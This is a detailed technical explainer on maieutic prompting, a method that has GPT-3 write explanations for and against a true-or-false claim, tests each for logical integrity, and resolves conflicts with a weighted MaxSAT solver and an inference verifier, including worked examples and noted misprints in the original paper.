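# Maieutic prompting: choosing true answers from a model's explanations for and against a claim

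## What is maieutic prompting, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Maieutic prompting is a method for deciding whether a claim is true with a language model that often contradicts itself. To test the claim "War cannot have a tie", for example, the user has the model continue the text "War cannot have a tie? True, because", and the model writes that a war always has a victor and a loser. The user then tries "False, because", and the model writes that many wars have ended without a declared victor. The user next tests each explanation as a claim. The model answers True to "wars always have a victor and a loser", but it also answers True to the opposite statement, so its verdict on that explanation is unreliable. The user therefore asks for reasons again, this time about the explanation, and the model writes that the loser is sometimes unclear. A separate program, the solver, takes all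 the statements, the model's confidence in each one, and a record of which ones support or contradict each other, and picks the truth values that best fit this information. In this example, it labels "wars always have a victor and a loser" false, the statements about unclear endings true, and the original claim false, which is correct.

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Qin and colleagues, 2022) first described the method. Jaehun Jung led the team of seven researchers from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They posted the paper in May 2022 and published it that December at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. On three sets of true-or-false questions, they reported up to 20% better accuracy than other prompting methods.

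### Prompting before maieutic prompting

Maieutic prompting uses a language model both to generate explanations and to judge claims. The model calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It generates new text, such as an explanation, by drawing from these probabilities one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. To get a verdict on a claim, a user gives the claim to the model, compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, and takes the larger. The original experiments used GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

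In few-shot prompting, users put a few solved examples before a claim, because the claim alone gives the model little sign of what sort of continuation they want. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into its input. Few-shot prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, the older practice, changes them and usually needs thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Jung and colleagues used six examples. In their notation, the few-shot answer to a claim Q is whichever verdict A, True or False, has the higher probability p(A | Q, C), where C is the set of examples.

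In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added reasoning steps between the question and the answer in each example, a format the model then imitates. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they included reasoning steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters; smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense. For a true-or-false claim, the model first writes an explanation E, drawn from p(E | Q, C), and then gives the verdict A with the higher p(A | Q, E, C).

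Self-consistency is a remedy for mistakes in a single chain of thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains for each question and took the most common final answer. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones do. That is plausible for arithmetic, where mistakes can lead to many different numbers, but on a true-or-false claim, every chain that gets the verdict wrong gives the same wrong answer. Self-consistency still improved PaLM's accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but by less (6.3 points).

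Generated knowledge prompting (GKP) asks a model for facts instead of reasoning steps. In the version from *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 writes statements related to the question, usually 20 of them. A second model answers the question once by itself and once with each statement in front of it, and the most confident prediction becomes the answer. One test item claimed that part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. The second model answered yes by itself, but no when the statement "The player with the lowest score wins" came before the question. It was about equally confident in the wrong answer and the right one, since the probability it gave its answer rounded to 1.00 both times.

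### Three errors in GPT-3's explanations

All of these methods depend on the model to write sound explanations and draw the right verdict from them. Self-consistency uses many explanations but counts only their final answers, and Jung and colleagues doubted that a vote would remove the incorrect explanations and keep the rest. To see how bad the explanations were, they put 100 questions from CommonsenseQA 2.0, a collection of true-or-false commonsense questions, to GPT-3, reviewed the results by hand, and found three kinds of error. Sean Welleck, a co-author, discussed an example of each in his slides for a September 2022 talk, Welleck (2022), *Maeutic Prompting* (the spelling is his).

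In 41% of cases, the explanation did not lead to the answer. Given the claim "Smoke is not the source of fire", GPT-3 correctly wrote that smoke is a result of fire, which supports the claim, but then concluded that the claim was false.

In 33% of cases GPT-3 gave the same verdict on a statement and on its opposite. It answered True to "One is a number that comes after zero" and True again to "One is a number that comes before zero". Welleck wrote the missing requirement as a formula, f(p) ⟹ ¬f(¬p), where f(p) means that the model accepts the statement p. In words, a model that accepts a statement should reject its negation. ("Before" is not strictly the negation of "after", but for two different numbers it comes to the same thing.)

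GPT-3 rejected its own explanation in 35% of cases. For example, it said that the claim that butterflies fly with 3 wings was false because butterflies have 4 wings. When given "Butterflies have 4 wings" as a new claim, it also answered False, because butterflies have 2 wings on each side of their body. Welleck set a simpler requirement here, that f(p) should hold if the model asserts p.

The three rates add up to 109%, so some questions must have produced more than one error. The butterfly case shows how this can happen. The second verdict rejects a claim that its own explanation supports, since two wings on each side make four. The smoke example has the same problem. We don't know how many of the 100 questions were free of all three errors, but it cannot be more than 59.

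These figures are rough, because a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The rates may well be lower on ordinary questions, since CommonsenseQA 2.0 contains questions collected to mislead a language model. The figures also describe only one model, text-davinci-001, an early version of GPT-3.

They seem to conflict with a check that Wei and colleagues made of another Google model, LaMDA. Of 50 chains of thought that had reached the correct answer to a mathematics problem, 48 were sound throughout. But a model is unlikely to reach the right number by luck, whereas a guess at a true-or-false question is right half the time. A correct true-or-false verdict is therefore much weaker evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound, and a bad explanation can pass unnoticed.

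Their inspection led Jung and colleagues to ask whether a correct explanation guarantees that the model will give the answer that goes with it, and whether a wrong explanation can still help someone find the right answer.

The smoke example shows that there is no guarantee. It is less obvious whether wrong explanations can help, and maieutic prompting is an attempt to show that they can. In the war example, the explanation "there is always a victor and a loser" is false. Refuting it does not refute the claim that war cannot have a tie, since people can give bad arguments for true claims. But asking the model for reasons against the claim produced the statement that the loser is sometimes unclear, which does count against the claim. A user who stopped at the model's first explanation would not have seen that statement.

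Maieutic prompting addresses these errors fairly directly. GPT-3 could not reliably get from "smoke is a result of fire" to the right verdict, so the method starts with the verdict. The model writes reasons for True and reasons for False, and a later step works out what follows from what. Because of the one-and-zero error, the method also asks the model to judge every explanation and its negation. Jung and colleagues call an explanation logically integral if the two verdicts differ, and they trust the model's verdict only on such statements. Giving explanations back to the model as new claims exposes the butterfly error.

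Maieutic prompting puts the verdict before the reasons, but it treats both "True" and "False" as suppositions, used to draw out explanations for the solver before any answer is chosen. When Wei and colleagues moved the chain of thought after the answer, the model did about as well as with no chain of thought at all. But in their test, the model had already committed to an answer, so nothing it wrote afterwards could change it.

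### The Socratic name

"Maieutic" comes from the Greek word for midwifery. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares himself to a midwife because he helps other people bring out their own ideas. A footnote in *Maieutic Prompting*, based on the classical scholar Gregory Vlastos (1991), describes a method of elimination in which Socrates draws out what his partner's beliefs imply and discards the hypotheses that lead to contradictions.

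Maieutic prompting resembles Socratic questioning until a contradiction appears. The language model supplies the statements, as Socrates' partner does, and neither looks anything up. A person talking with Socrates can see the contradiction and take something back or define a term more carefully. With GPT-3, a solver outside the model resolves the conflict by arithmetic instead. The model doesn't change, so it can produce the same contradiction again. Plato's dialogues also often end with the question still open, whereas the solver must return True or False.

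### OpenAI's description of the method

Many people will have met maieutic prompting through OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability*, a guide for GPT-3 users that the company published on 12 September 2022 and has since marked as archived. The guide also covers chain of thought, self-consistency and several other techniques. OpenAI explained that those techniques aim to make a correct answer more likely, while maieutic prompting has the model generate both correct and incorrect explanations and uses the relationships between them to guess which set is correct. OpenAI called the method complicated and cited it as a case where many relationships together make a system more reliable than any of its parts.

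The outline is accurate except on two points. OpenAI wrote that for each pair of statements one should "use the model" to find out whether they imply or contradict each other. In the main experiments of Jung and colleagues, a separate and much smaller model, the verifier, did this instead of GPT-3. The verifier was a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned for natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of sentences as entailing, contradicting or neutral. Jung and colleagues also ran a variant without the verifier, in which they used GPT-3's own probabilities to measure how well an explanation fitted its parent claim, but GPT-3 did not label pairs of statements there either. This matters to anyone rebuilding the method from the guide, because GPT-3 failed in the smoke example at telling what one sentence implied about another, and it could make the same error if given that task again.

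OpenAI's guide also described a wider range of questions than the method was tested on. It said the method starts from a multiple-choice question or a true-or-false statement, and listed as a limitation that it seems to apply only to questions that can be posed as multiple-choice. *Maieutic Prompting* used three question sets, all made up of claims to judge true or false, and lists this restriction among its limitations. A week after the guide appeared, Welleck included "more complex label space", meaning more than two possible answers, among the next steps. One could split a four-way question into four claims and tell the solver that exactly one is true, but Jung and colleagues did not test that.

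OpenAI's version also has a smaller error in the test for logical integrity. It shows the model the original question together with the explanation, and the user checks whether reversing the explanation reverses the answer. In the paper, the model judges the explanation and its negation separately, with only the few-shot examples as context.

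## How is the tree of explanations built?

Jung and colleagues build the tree by prompting GPT-3 to explain why a statement is true, or why it is false, and separately to judge whether a statement is true. The claim is the root of the tree, and each explanation goes below the statement it is about.

### Reasons for both verdicts

A request for reasons includes a verdict, which GPT-3 then has to justify. If Q is the claim, A the supplied verdict and C the six solved examples at the top of the prompt, the explanation is a random draw from the model's probabilities:

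E_A ~ p(E | Q, A, C), once with A = True and once with A = False

The two draws give a pair (E_T, E_F), one explanation for each verdict. In a chain of thought, the model draws the explanation from p(E | Q, C), without conditioning on the answer A. For the claim that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, a chain of thought reads "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek. Therefore, the answer is False", while the maieutic version reads "False, because Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek". In the maieutic version, the word "False" is already in the text that GPT-3 continues, so it affects the probability of every word that follows.

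Jung and colleagues call this abductive generation. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used "abduction" for reasoning from an observed fact back to a hypothesis that would explain it. GPT-3 instead has to explain two opposite verdicts, neither of which anyone has observed and one of which is always wrong.

Maieutic prompting supplies the verdict before the model writes its explanation, for two reasons. A model that explains before it answers has to write something that favours one answer, so it may never give reasons for the other. When it has to defend each verdict in turn, it often produces reasons that it would not otherwise have written. Jung and colleagues also expected the verdict to make explanations more specific, since language models tend to write bland, generic text. They based both arguments on intuition. Accuracy fell when they left the verdict out, but they did not measure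 whether the explanations became blander.

When the prompt tells GPT-3 that a claim is true or false, the explanation it writes does not always support that verdict. The first version of *Maieutic Prompting*, posted in May 2022, includes several complete trees, and some of their explanations support the opposite verdict. Asked why it was true that the Earth is made primarily of air and helium, GPT-3 wrote that the Earth is composed of gas, rocks and metal. Asked why it was false that going far enough west from the west coast brings you to the east coast, it wrote that going far enough in any direction brings you to the opposite coast. Another explanation for the same verdict did support it, but only by inventing an "end of the earth" where the traveller has to stop. The labels E_T and E_F therefore show what the prompt asked for but are a poor guide to what a statement implies, which is one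 reason to have a separate verifier compare the statements.

### The integrity test

The integrity test compares GPT-3's verdicts on an explanation and on its negation. If v(E) is the verdict on E, and ¬E is the negation of E, then:

integral(E) = 1 if v(E) ≠ v(¬E), and 0 otherwise

There are four possible outcomes.

| Verdict on E | Verdict on ¬E | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | integral/True |
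| False | True | integral/False |
| True | True | not integral |
| False | False | not integral |

An integral/False statement is as useful as an integral/True one. If GPT-3 consistently judges one of its own explanations false, the solver has evidence against that explanation.

Jung and colleagues mention two ways to negate a statement, either putting a prefix such as "It is wrong to say that" in front of it or having the model rewrite it. The prefix always produces a real negation, but sometimes an awkward one. GPT-3 failed the test on "You cannot reach the east coast by going west". With the prefix, the negation is "It is wrong to say that you cannot reach the east coast by going west", and a model could fail on that because of the double negative, even if it knows the geography. A rewritten sentence reads more naturally but may not be the exact opposite. If the model turned "wars always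 have a victor" into "wars never have a victor", both statements would be false, and a model that judged both correctly would fail the test.

The test checks whether a model's verdict is stable, so a false statement that the model consistently accepts will pass. In one tree, GPT-3 accepted the statement "Every living being is capable of getting energy from lower in the food chain" and rejected its negation, so the statement counts as integral/True. But the statement is false, because plants get their energy from sunlight.

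The test is also fairly easy to pass. A model that answered by tossing a coin would pass half the time, because two independent tosses differ with probability 1/2. GPT-3's 33% error rate on opposite statements corresponds to a pass rate of 67%, but the comparison is loose because those were benchmark questions and GPT-3 wrote an explanation before each verdict. One pass is only modest evidence that the model contains any knowledge about the statement. The test is better at catching a model that answers True to everything, because it gives the same answer both times.

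The size of the margin doesn't affect whether the model passes the test. A model that gives True a probability of 51% on the statement and 49% on its negation passes, just as it would with 99% and 1%. The belief weight, which the solver uses later, comes from the same probabilities and does reflect the margin.

### Recursion, stopping and pruning

If an explanation fails the test, GPT-3 treats it as a new claim and writes one explanation of why it is true and another of why it is false. The subscripts record the path from the root, so E_TF is a reason why E_T is false, drawn from p(E | E_T, False, C). Each branch grows until a statement passes the test or the branch reaches a depth limit. The method prunes any statement at the limit that still fails, along with whatever depended on it.

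Jung and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the claim about travelling west, using one explanation per verdict and a depth limit of 2:

1. For True, GPT-3 wrote that the Earth is round and that a traveller who keeps going in any direction will return to the start. This passed, so the branch ended there.
2. For False, it wrote "You cannot reach the east coast by going west". This failed, so GPT-3 had to explain it in turn.
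3. As a reason why that statement was true, it wrote that you can reach the east coast by going west around the world. This passed.
4. As a reason why it was false, it wrote that travelling in a specific straight line eventually takes you to the other side. This failed at the depth limit, so it was dropped.

Pruning kept the statement from step 3, even though it contradicts the sentence it was supposed to defend, and removed the one from step 4, which is a reasonable objection to that sentence. This can happen because pruning depends only on stability. It did no harm here because the two statements make much the same point.

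Pruning works upwards from the bottom of the tree. If it removes both explanations of a failed statement, that statement becomes the end of its branch and is removed too. A failed statement therefore stays only if at least one explanation below it passed the test. In the example, "You cannot reach the east coast by going west" stays because the statement from step 3 passed. After pruning, every branch ends in a statement on which GPT-3's verdict is stable. Statements higher up may be unstable, and the solver has to infer their truth values from the rest.

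Self-consistency samples only explanations that are one step from the claim. Jung and colleagues hypothesized that a method should also check whether the explanations are credible and agree with each other.

Explanations lower in the tree can drift from the original claim, because the prompt for each one contains its parent but not the claim itself. In the tree about air and helium, one explanation described the Earth's core, mantle and crust. The explanation below it was that this is the generally accepted model of the Earth's interior, which is a sensible reason to believe its parent but has no direct bearing on air or helium. Trees deeper than two levels brought no further gain in accuracy, and Jung and colleagues blamed this kind of drift.

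### Settings and cost

For the main experiments, Jung and colleagues set the depth limit to 2. At depth 1, GPT-3 wrote three explanations for True and three for False. At depth 2, it wrote one explanation for True and one for False below each statement that had failed. A tree can therefore have at most 6 + 12 = 18 explanations. They chose settings like these by measuring accuracy on the development sets, the parts of the benchmarks set aside for tuning.

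At depth 1, GPT-3 generated explanations with nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones, up to a total probability of p. Random draws are needed here because three identical explanations would be no better than one. At depth 2, it used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This gives the same text every time, but the method needs only one explanation per verdict at that level.

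The published value of p is 1.0, which keeps every token and is therefore ordinary random sampling. The May 2022 version gave p = 0.7, with the same accuracy figures on all three benchmarks. Jung and colleagues probably corrected the description without rerunning the experiments, but the difference matters to anyone trying to reproduce the results.

A full tree takes 18 requests for explanations and 36 for verdicts, because GPT-3 judges each explanation and its negation. If GPT-3 also rewrites the negations, that adds 18 requests. Ordinary few-shot prompting needs one verdict. Each verdict takes little compute compared with an explanation because it needs only the probabilities of the next word, and requests at the same depth can run at the same time. The verifier, a model far smaller than GPT-3, then compares every statement with every other in both directions. The claim and the 18 explanations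 make 19 statements, so there are 19 × 18 = 342 ordered pairs.

Most trees should need less computation than this. Each explanation that passes at depth 1 means two fewer explanations and four fewer verdicts at depth 2, so if k of the six pass, GPT-3 writes 18 − 2k explanations and gives 36 − 4k verdicts. The verifier checks all 342 pairs only if all six explanations fail at depth 1 and all twelve pass at depth 2.

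Without the stopping rule, deeper trees would soon become expensive. With w explanations per verdict at depth 1 and one per verdict below that, a full tree of depth D has

2w(2^D − 1)

explanations. For w = 3 this gives 18 at depth 2, 42 at depth 3 and 186 at depth 5. The verifier's work grows faster still: a full tree of depth 3 has 43 × 42 = 1,806 ordered pairs.

### A misprint in the published algorithm

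In the main text of *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung and colleagues stop expanding the tree at statements that are logically integral, but the pseudocode in the appendix (Algorithm 1) reverses this rule. It calls for further explanations when integral(E) = 1, so GPT-3 would explain the statements that pass the test for logical integrity and not those that fail. Two of Welleck's slides, headed "Expand if not logically integral" and "Stop if logically integral", agree with the main text, as do the worked trees. The condition in the pseudocode is therefore almost certainly a misprint, though it appears in both versions of the paper.

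Following the printed condition would produce a very different method. In the war example, "Wars always have a victor and a loser" fails the test, so the printed algorithm would generate nothing below it and then prune it. The useful remark about unclear losers would never appear. Worse, the algorithm applies the same condition to the original claim. A claim on which GPT-3 contradicted itself would get no explanations, although such claims are the main reason for using the method.

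Changing the 1 to a 0 only partly fixes it, because GPT-3 would then write no explanations for a claim that itself passes the test. In the main text, GPT-3 always explains the claim first. A version that matches the text must always explain the claim and apply the corrected condition only to the explanations.

Jung and colleagues also don't say what happens when pruning removes every branch. If taken literally, the pruning loop would then test the claim itself, the only statement left. If the claim passes, the solver can only return GPT-3's own answer, as few-shot prompting would. If it fails, the loop deletes the claim too, leaving nothing to solve. The obvious remedy would be to fall back on the few-shot answer.

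A tree should rarely lose all six of its branches. A branch disappears only if an explanation and both of the explanations below it fail. If each statement had an even chance of passing, independently of the others, one branch in eight would disappear, and all six would disappear for about one claim in 262,000. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a model that handles a subject poorly may well be unstable on everything it writes about it. The true rate is therefore probably higher, and highest for claims on the subjects the model handles worst.

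### The war tree in full

Jung and colleagues introduce the method in *Maieutic Prompting* with a short version of the tree for "War cannot have a tie." The full tree has six explanations left after pruning.

| Explanation | Written as a reason why | Integrity test |
|---|---|---|
| "In order for one side to win a war, the other side must lose" | the claim is true | integral/True |
| "In the context of a war, there is always a victor and a loser" | the claim is true | not integral |
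| "In any conflict there is a winner and a loser" | the victor-and-loser statement is true | integral/False |
| Both sides may claim victory, or the loser may be unclear | the victor-and-loser statement is false | integral/True |
| "Historically there have been many wars where no victor was declared" | the claim is false | integral/True |
| The Korean War ended in an armistice, without a winner | the claim is false | integral/True |

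The original numbering has a gap on each side, so one explanation for True and one for False are missing from depth 1. Presumably both failed the test, as did the explanations below them. In that case, GPT-3 wrote six explanations at depth 1, three of which failed, and six more at depth 2. That makes 12 explanations and 24 verdicts. The six explanations that survived and the claim make seven statements, or 42 ordered pairs for the verifier.

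Only one of the surviving explanations, the victor-and-loser statement, needed explanations of its own. When asked to defend it, GPT-3 produced little more than a broader version about conflicts in general, which it consistently rejected. This does not prove the original statement false, because something can be true of wars without being true of every conflict. GPT-3's explanation of why the statement was false, which it consistently accepted, counts against the statement more directly.

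The first explanation in the table is arguably true but has little bearing on the claim. If one side wins, the other must lose, but a war can still end with no winner. GPT-3 accepted the explanation and rejected its negation, but the solver still labelled it false, because the solver's labels don't depend only on GPT-3's verdict on each statement.

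## How does the solver turn the tree into an answer?

After pruning, the tree usually contains statements that cannot all be true, because GPT-3 wrote reasons for both verdicts. To settle the conflict, the solver needs a weight for each belief and relation, and a rule for choosing which to discard.

### Weighted MaxSAT

Computer scientists call this kind of problem weighted maximum satisfiability, or weighted MaxSAT. Bacchus and Järvisalo (2016), in *Algorithms for Maximum Satisfiability with Applications to AI*, define it for variables that are each true or false. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables joined by "or", such as x ∨ ¬y. An assignment gives every variable a truth value, and it satisfies a clause if at least one item in the clause is true. Every clause has a weight, and the best assignment satisfies clauses with the greatest total weight.

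The implication "E implies Q", written E → Q, is also a clause, because it means the same as ¬E ∨ Q. It is false only when E is true and Q is false, so any assignment that makes E false satisfies it, whatever the value of Q. This explains much of what the solver does with a maieutic tree.

Take the claim Q, "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", and the explanation E, "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek". Suppose that a model holds E with a weight of 0.9 but also leans towards Q with a weight of 0.6, and that E → ¬Q has a weight of 1. (These numbers are invented.) There are four assignments:

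| E | Q | Clauses satisfied | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | E; Q | 1.5 |
| True | False | E; E → ¬Q | 1.9 |
| False | True | E → ¬Q; Q | 1.6 |
| False | False | E → ¬Q | 1.0 |

No assignment satisfies all three clauses. The best one makes E true and Q false, which violates only the clause with the lowest weight, the model's leaning towards Q.

Some MaxSAT problems also contain hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, so they may have no solution. Maieutic prompting uses only soft clauses, which an assignment may break for a penalty, so the solver can always return an answer, however badly the statements conflict. The truth values it returns may not be fully consistent, since even the best assignment may break some clauses.

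### Belief weights

GPT-3 has already judged each explanation E and its negation ¬E for the integrity test. Jung and colleagues reuse the probabilities from those verdicts to calculate a belief weight, so this step needs no further requests:

w_E = [p(T | E) − p(T | ¬E)] / [p(T | E) + p(T | ¬E)]

p(T | E) is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to "True" when judging E. If this probability is 99% for a statement and 1% for its negation, the weight is 0.98. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the weight is only 0.02.

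The formula depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which produces some odd results. If GPT-3 assigns a 96% probability to the statement and 4% to its negation, the weight is 0.92. The weight is also 0.92 for 51% and 2%, although the statement is rated barely more likely to be true than false and only the negation's probability is close to 0% or 100%. For 98% and 49%, the weight drops to 0.33, although the statement is rated almost certainly true.

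Only the leaves, the statements at the ends of branches, get a belief clause. For a leaf E, the clause is E if the leaf is integral/True and ¬E if it is integral/False. Explanations higher in the tree get no belief clause because GPT-3's answers about them were inconsistent. The claim doesn't get one either, even if GPT-3's answers about it are consistent, so GPT-3's direct answer affects the result only through the explanations.

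As printed, the formula has the wrong sign for integral/False leaves. Suppose GPT-3 gives "True" 5% on a statement E and 95% on its negation. The clause ¬E then gets a weight of −0.9, which would penalize making E false even though GPT-3's verdicts support doing so. Jung and colleagues must mean the absolute value, 0.9. A programmer who copied the formula literally might not notice, because recent versions of PySAT, a Python toolkit for logic problems, accept negative weights without raising an error.

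The May 2022 version of *Maieutic Prompting* had a different formula, without the subtraction:

p(T | E) / [p(T | E) + p(T | ¬E)]

For the same rejected statement, this gives a weight of 0.05. The penalty for marking a statement true would be tiny when GPT-3 firmly rejects it, and larger when GPT-3 is less certain. Taking the absolute value of the subtraction fixes this.

### From likelihoods to a verifier

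Jung and colleagues describe two ways to obtain the relation clauses. In the first, GPT-3's own probabilities measure how well an explanation fits the verdict it was written for. If GPT-3 wrote E as a reason for verdict A on the claim Q, the weight of the relation is

w_(E,Q,A) = p(E | Q, A) / [p(E | Q, A) + p(E | Q, ¬A)]

For the Kirk explanation, the formula compares the sentence's probability after "False, because", the prompt GPT-3 wrote it from, with its probability after "True, because". If the sentence is three times as probable after "False", the weight is 0.75. For an explanation E with parent Q, the clause is E → Q if E is a reason for True, and E → ¬Q if E is a reason for False.

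A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound quickly. If each of 20 tokens is 10% more probable after "False" than after "True", the sentence is 6.7 times as probable after "False", and the weight is 0.87. A sentence that is equally probable after either verdict still gets a weight of 0.5.

The direction of the clause is a bigger problem, because it depends on the verdict in the prompt. For example, the solver would still treat GPT-3's sentence about gas, rocks and metal as implying that the Earth is made primarily of air and helium. A low likelihood could weaken the clause but not reverse its direction.

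Jung and colleagues gave a different reason for looking further. The likelihood weight covers only a statement and its parent, so it can't register a contradiction between two explanations on different branches. For their main experiments, they replaced these clauses with ones from the verifier, which, according to Welleck's slides, had been fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for inference. *Maieutic Prompting* gives the rules for turning its labels into clauses:

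| Verifier's label for (E1, E2) | Clause |
|---|---|
| E1 entails E2 | E1 → E2 |
| E1 contradicts E2 | E1 → ¬E2 |
| Neutral | none |

These clauses can link any two statements in the tree. They replace all the earlier ones, so the words "True, because" and "False, because" no longer directly affect the solver. If the verifier interprets the sentence about gas, rocks and metal correctly, that sentence now counts against the claim that GPT-3 generated it to support.

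Each of these clauses has a weight of 1. Jung and colleagues also tried weighting each clause by the verifier's confidence in its label, but this gave worse results than the fixed weight, and the likelihood weights gave even lower accuracy.

A belief weight can reach 1 only if GPT-3 gives "True" a probability of zero on either the statement or its negation, so in practice one relation outweighs any one belief. Suppose the verifier wrongly marks two leaves as contradictory, and GPT-3 believes both, with weights of 0.92 and 0.98. The two beliefs together weigh 1.90, but the solver can satisfy the relation by labeling just one of them false. If nothing else affects the choice, it rejects the 0.92 statement because of the verifier's mistake.

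This probably explains why, in the full war tree, the solver labelled "In order for one side to win a war, the other side must lose" false although GPT-3 consistently accepted it. The verifier presumably labelled the sentence as entailing that war cannot have a tie. Once other evidence had led the solver to label that claim false, it had to violate either the entailment, for a penalty of 1, or GPT-3's belief in the sentence, for a penalty of less than 1, so it violated the belief. A "false" label can therefore mean only that rejecting the statement carried the smallest penalty.

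Contradictions may count for more than entailments. E1 → ¬E2 and E2 → ¬E1 are the same clause, ¬E1 ∨ ¬E2, so a verifier that checks both directions will often produce it twice. If the program keeps both copies, the contradiction has weight 2 instead of 1. The extra weight usually makes little difference, because the solver usually gives up a belief before it violates a relation of weight 1.

### Finding the best assignment

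Jung and colleagues used a solver called RC2 (short for "relaxable cardinality constraints"). According to PySAT's documentation, RC2 solves a MaxSAT problem by repeatedly calling an ordinary satisfiability solver, which checks whether a set of clauses can all be true at once. If they can't, the satisfiability solver returns a core, which is a group of conflicting clauses. RC2 adds the smallest weight in the core to a running total, relaxes the group so that one clause may be false, and calls the satisfiability solver again. When no conflicts remain, the running total equals the smallest total weight of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied.

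In the Kirk example, the first core contains all three clauses. Their smallest weight is 0.6, so the best possible total is 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, as in the table.

RC2 is far more powerful than the task requires. The paper *RC2* reports that the solver won both the weighted and unweighted categories in the main track of the 2018 MaxSAT Evaluation, a competition for such programs. Bacchus and Järvisalo say that ordinary satisfiability solvers can handle more than 10 million variables. The largest maieutic tree in the main experiments has only 19, which allow 2^19 = 524,288 assignments, few enough for a computer to score them all. A full tree of depth 3 would have 43 variables and almost 9 trillion possible assignments, and a proper solver would start to be useful.

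Solvers of this type are exact, which means they return an assignment with the highest possible score. When maieutic prompting gives a wrong answer, the error therefore comes from the statements, the weights or the relations, and a better search would not fix it.

However, two assignments can tie for the best score. PySAT's documentation includes a problem in which three statements each have a weight of 1 and hard clauses forbid any two of them from being true together. Three assignments are equally good, and RC2 returns one of them. A maieutic tree produces a tie if, for example, the verifier labels every explanation neutral towards the claim. True and False then score the same, and the answer depends on how the solver searches. The few-shot answer could break this tie too.

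### The war example in numbers

A diagram in the May 2022 version of *Maieutic Prompting* gives weights for the short war tree, which has four statements:

- Q: war cannot have a tie.
- E_T: there is always a victor and a loser.
- E_F: there have been many wars where no victor was declared.
- E_TF: there can be cases where the loser is not clear.

E_F and E_TF are leaves, with belief weights of 0.92 and 0.98. E_T failed the integrity test and has no belief clause. The diagram also lists E_T → Q and E_F → ¬Q, each with weight 1, followed by an ellipsis. The calculation below assumes one more relation with weight 1, E_TF → ¬E_T, which Welleck's slides include in the other direction. The five weights total 4.90.

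With four statements there are 16 assignments. These are the most informative ones:

| E_T | E_F | E_TF | Q | Clauses broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | True | False | none | 4.90 |
| False | False | True | True | belief in E_F | 3.98 |
| False | True | True | True | E_F → ¬Q | 3.90 |
| True | False | False | True | beliefs in E_F and E_TF | 3.00 |
| True | True | True | False | E_T → Q; E_TF → ¬E_T | 2.90 |

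The first row is the best of all 16 and matches the solver's output in the diagram. It satisfies every clause, so RC2 would find it on the first call. To make the claim true, the solver would have to either set E_F, the explanation about wars without a declared victor, to false, which loses 0.92, or violate the clause that E_F contradicts the claim, which loses 1. The smaller loss leaves a total of 3.98, so False wins by 0.92.

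In the fourth row, the claim that wars always have a victor is true and both pieces of evidence against it are false. This assignment is consistent because it satisfies all three relations, but it requires the solver to reject two statements that GPT-3 rates as true with high confidence.

The exact margin depends on which formula produced the two belief weights. If Jung and colleagues used the May formula, the later formula would change the weights from 0.92 and 0.98 to 0.84 and 0.96, and False would win by 0.84.

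### What a refutation can do

Removing E_TF, which refutes E_T, does not change the margin, even though E_TF seems to show the value of asking GPT-3 about its own explanations. Without E_TF, its belief clause and its relation disappear, leaving three clauses with a total weight of 2.92. The best assignment with Q false satisfies all three. The best one with Q true violates the belief clause for E_F and scores 2.00, so the margin is still 0.92.

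Strictly speaking, the method would then prune E_T too, because it would be an unstable statement at the end of its branch. Only E_F and its relation to the claim would remain. The scores would be 1.92 and 1.00, again a margin of 0.92.

Even without the refutation, the solver would label E_T false, as long as E_T stayed in the tree. E_F makes the claim Q false, and because E_T implies Q, E_T must be false too.

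If E_T is false, the implication E_T → Q holds whether Q is true or false, so it gives the solver no information about Q.

A refutation becomes useful when something else supports the refuted statement. Suppose that GPT-3 had also written a defence of E_T, called E_TT, and accepted it with a weight of 0.90, and that the verifier had added E_TT → E_T. (In the actual tree, GPT-3 rejected its own defence of E_T.) This would create a believable chain from E_TT through E_T to the claim. Without E_TF, the solver would give up a weight of 0.90 by making Q false and 0.92 by making it true, so False would win by only 0.02. With E_TF in the tree, the solver has to give up either E_TT or E_TF whatever it decides about Q. The chain then no longer counts towards either answer, and the margin returns to 0.92.

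More generally, let s be the total belief weight of the statements that support E_T, and r the total weight of those that refute it. If E_T bears on the claim only through E_T → Q, it contributes

max(s − r, 0)

to the case for True, up to a ceiling of 1, the weight of that relation. A refutation can reduce this contribution to zero but never below it. In the war tree s was already zero, so E_TF had nothing to cancel.

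The exception is that the verifier might decide that the claim implies the explanation. "War cannot have a tie" arguably implies that there is always a victor and a loser. With an extra clause Q → E_T at a weight of 1, making the claim true would mean accepting E_T, and the solver would violate the least weight by rejecting both E_TF and E_F. The total weight of violated clauses would rise to 1.90, and the refutation would add 0.98 to the margin. The ellipsis in the diagram could stand for this relation, in which case E_TF contributed more to the margin than the calculation above suggests.

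The same reasoning shows what any leaf can contribute when it is linked directly to the claim:
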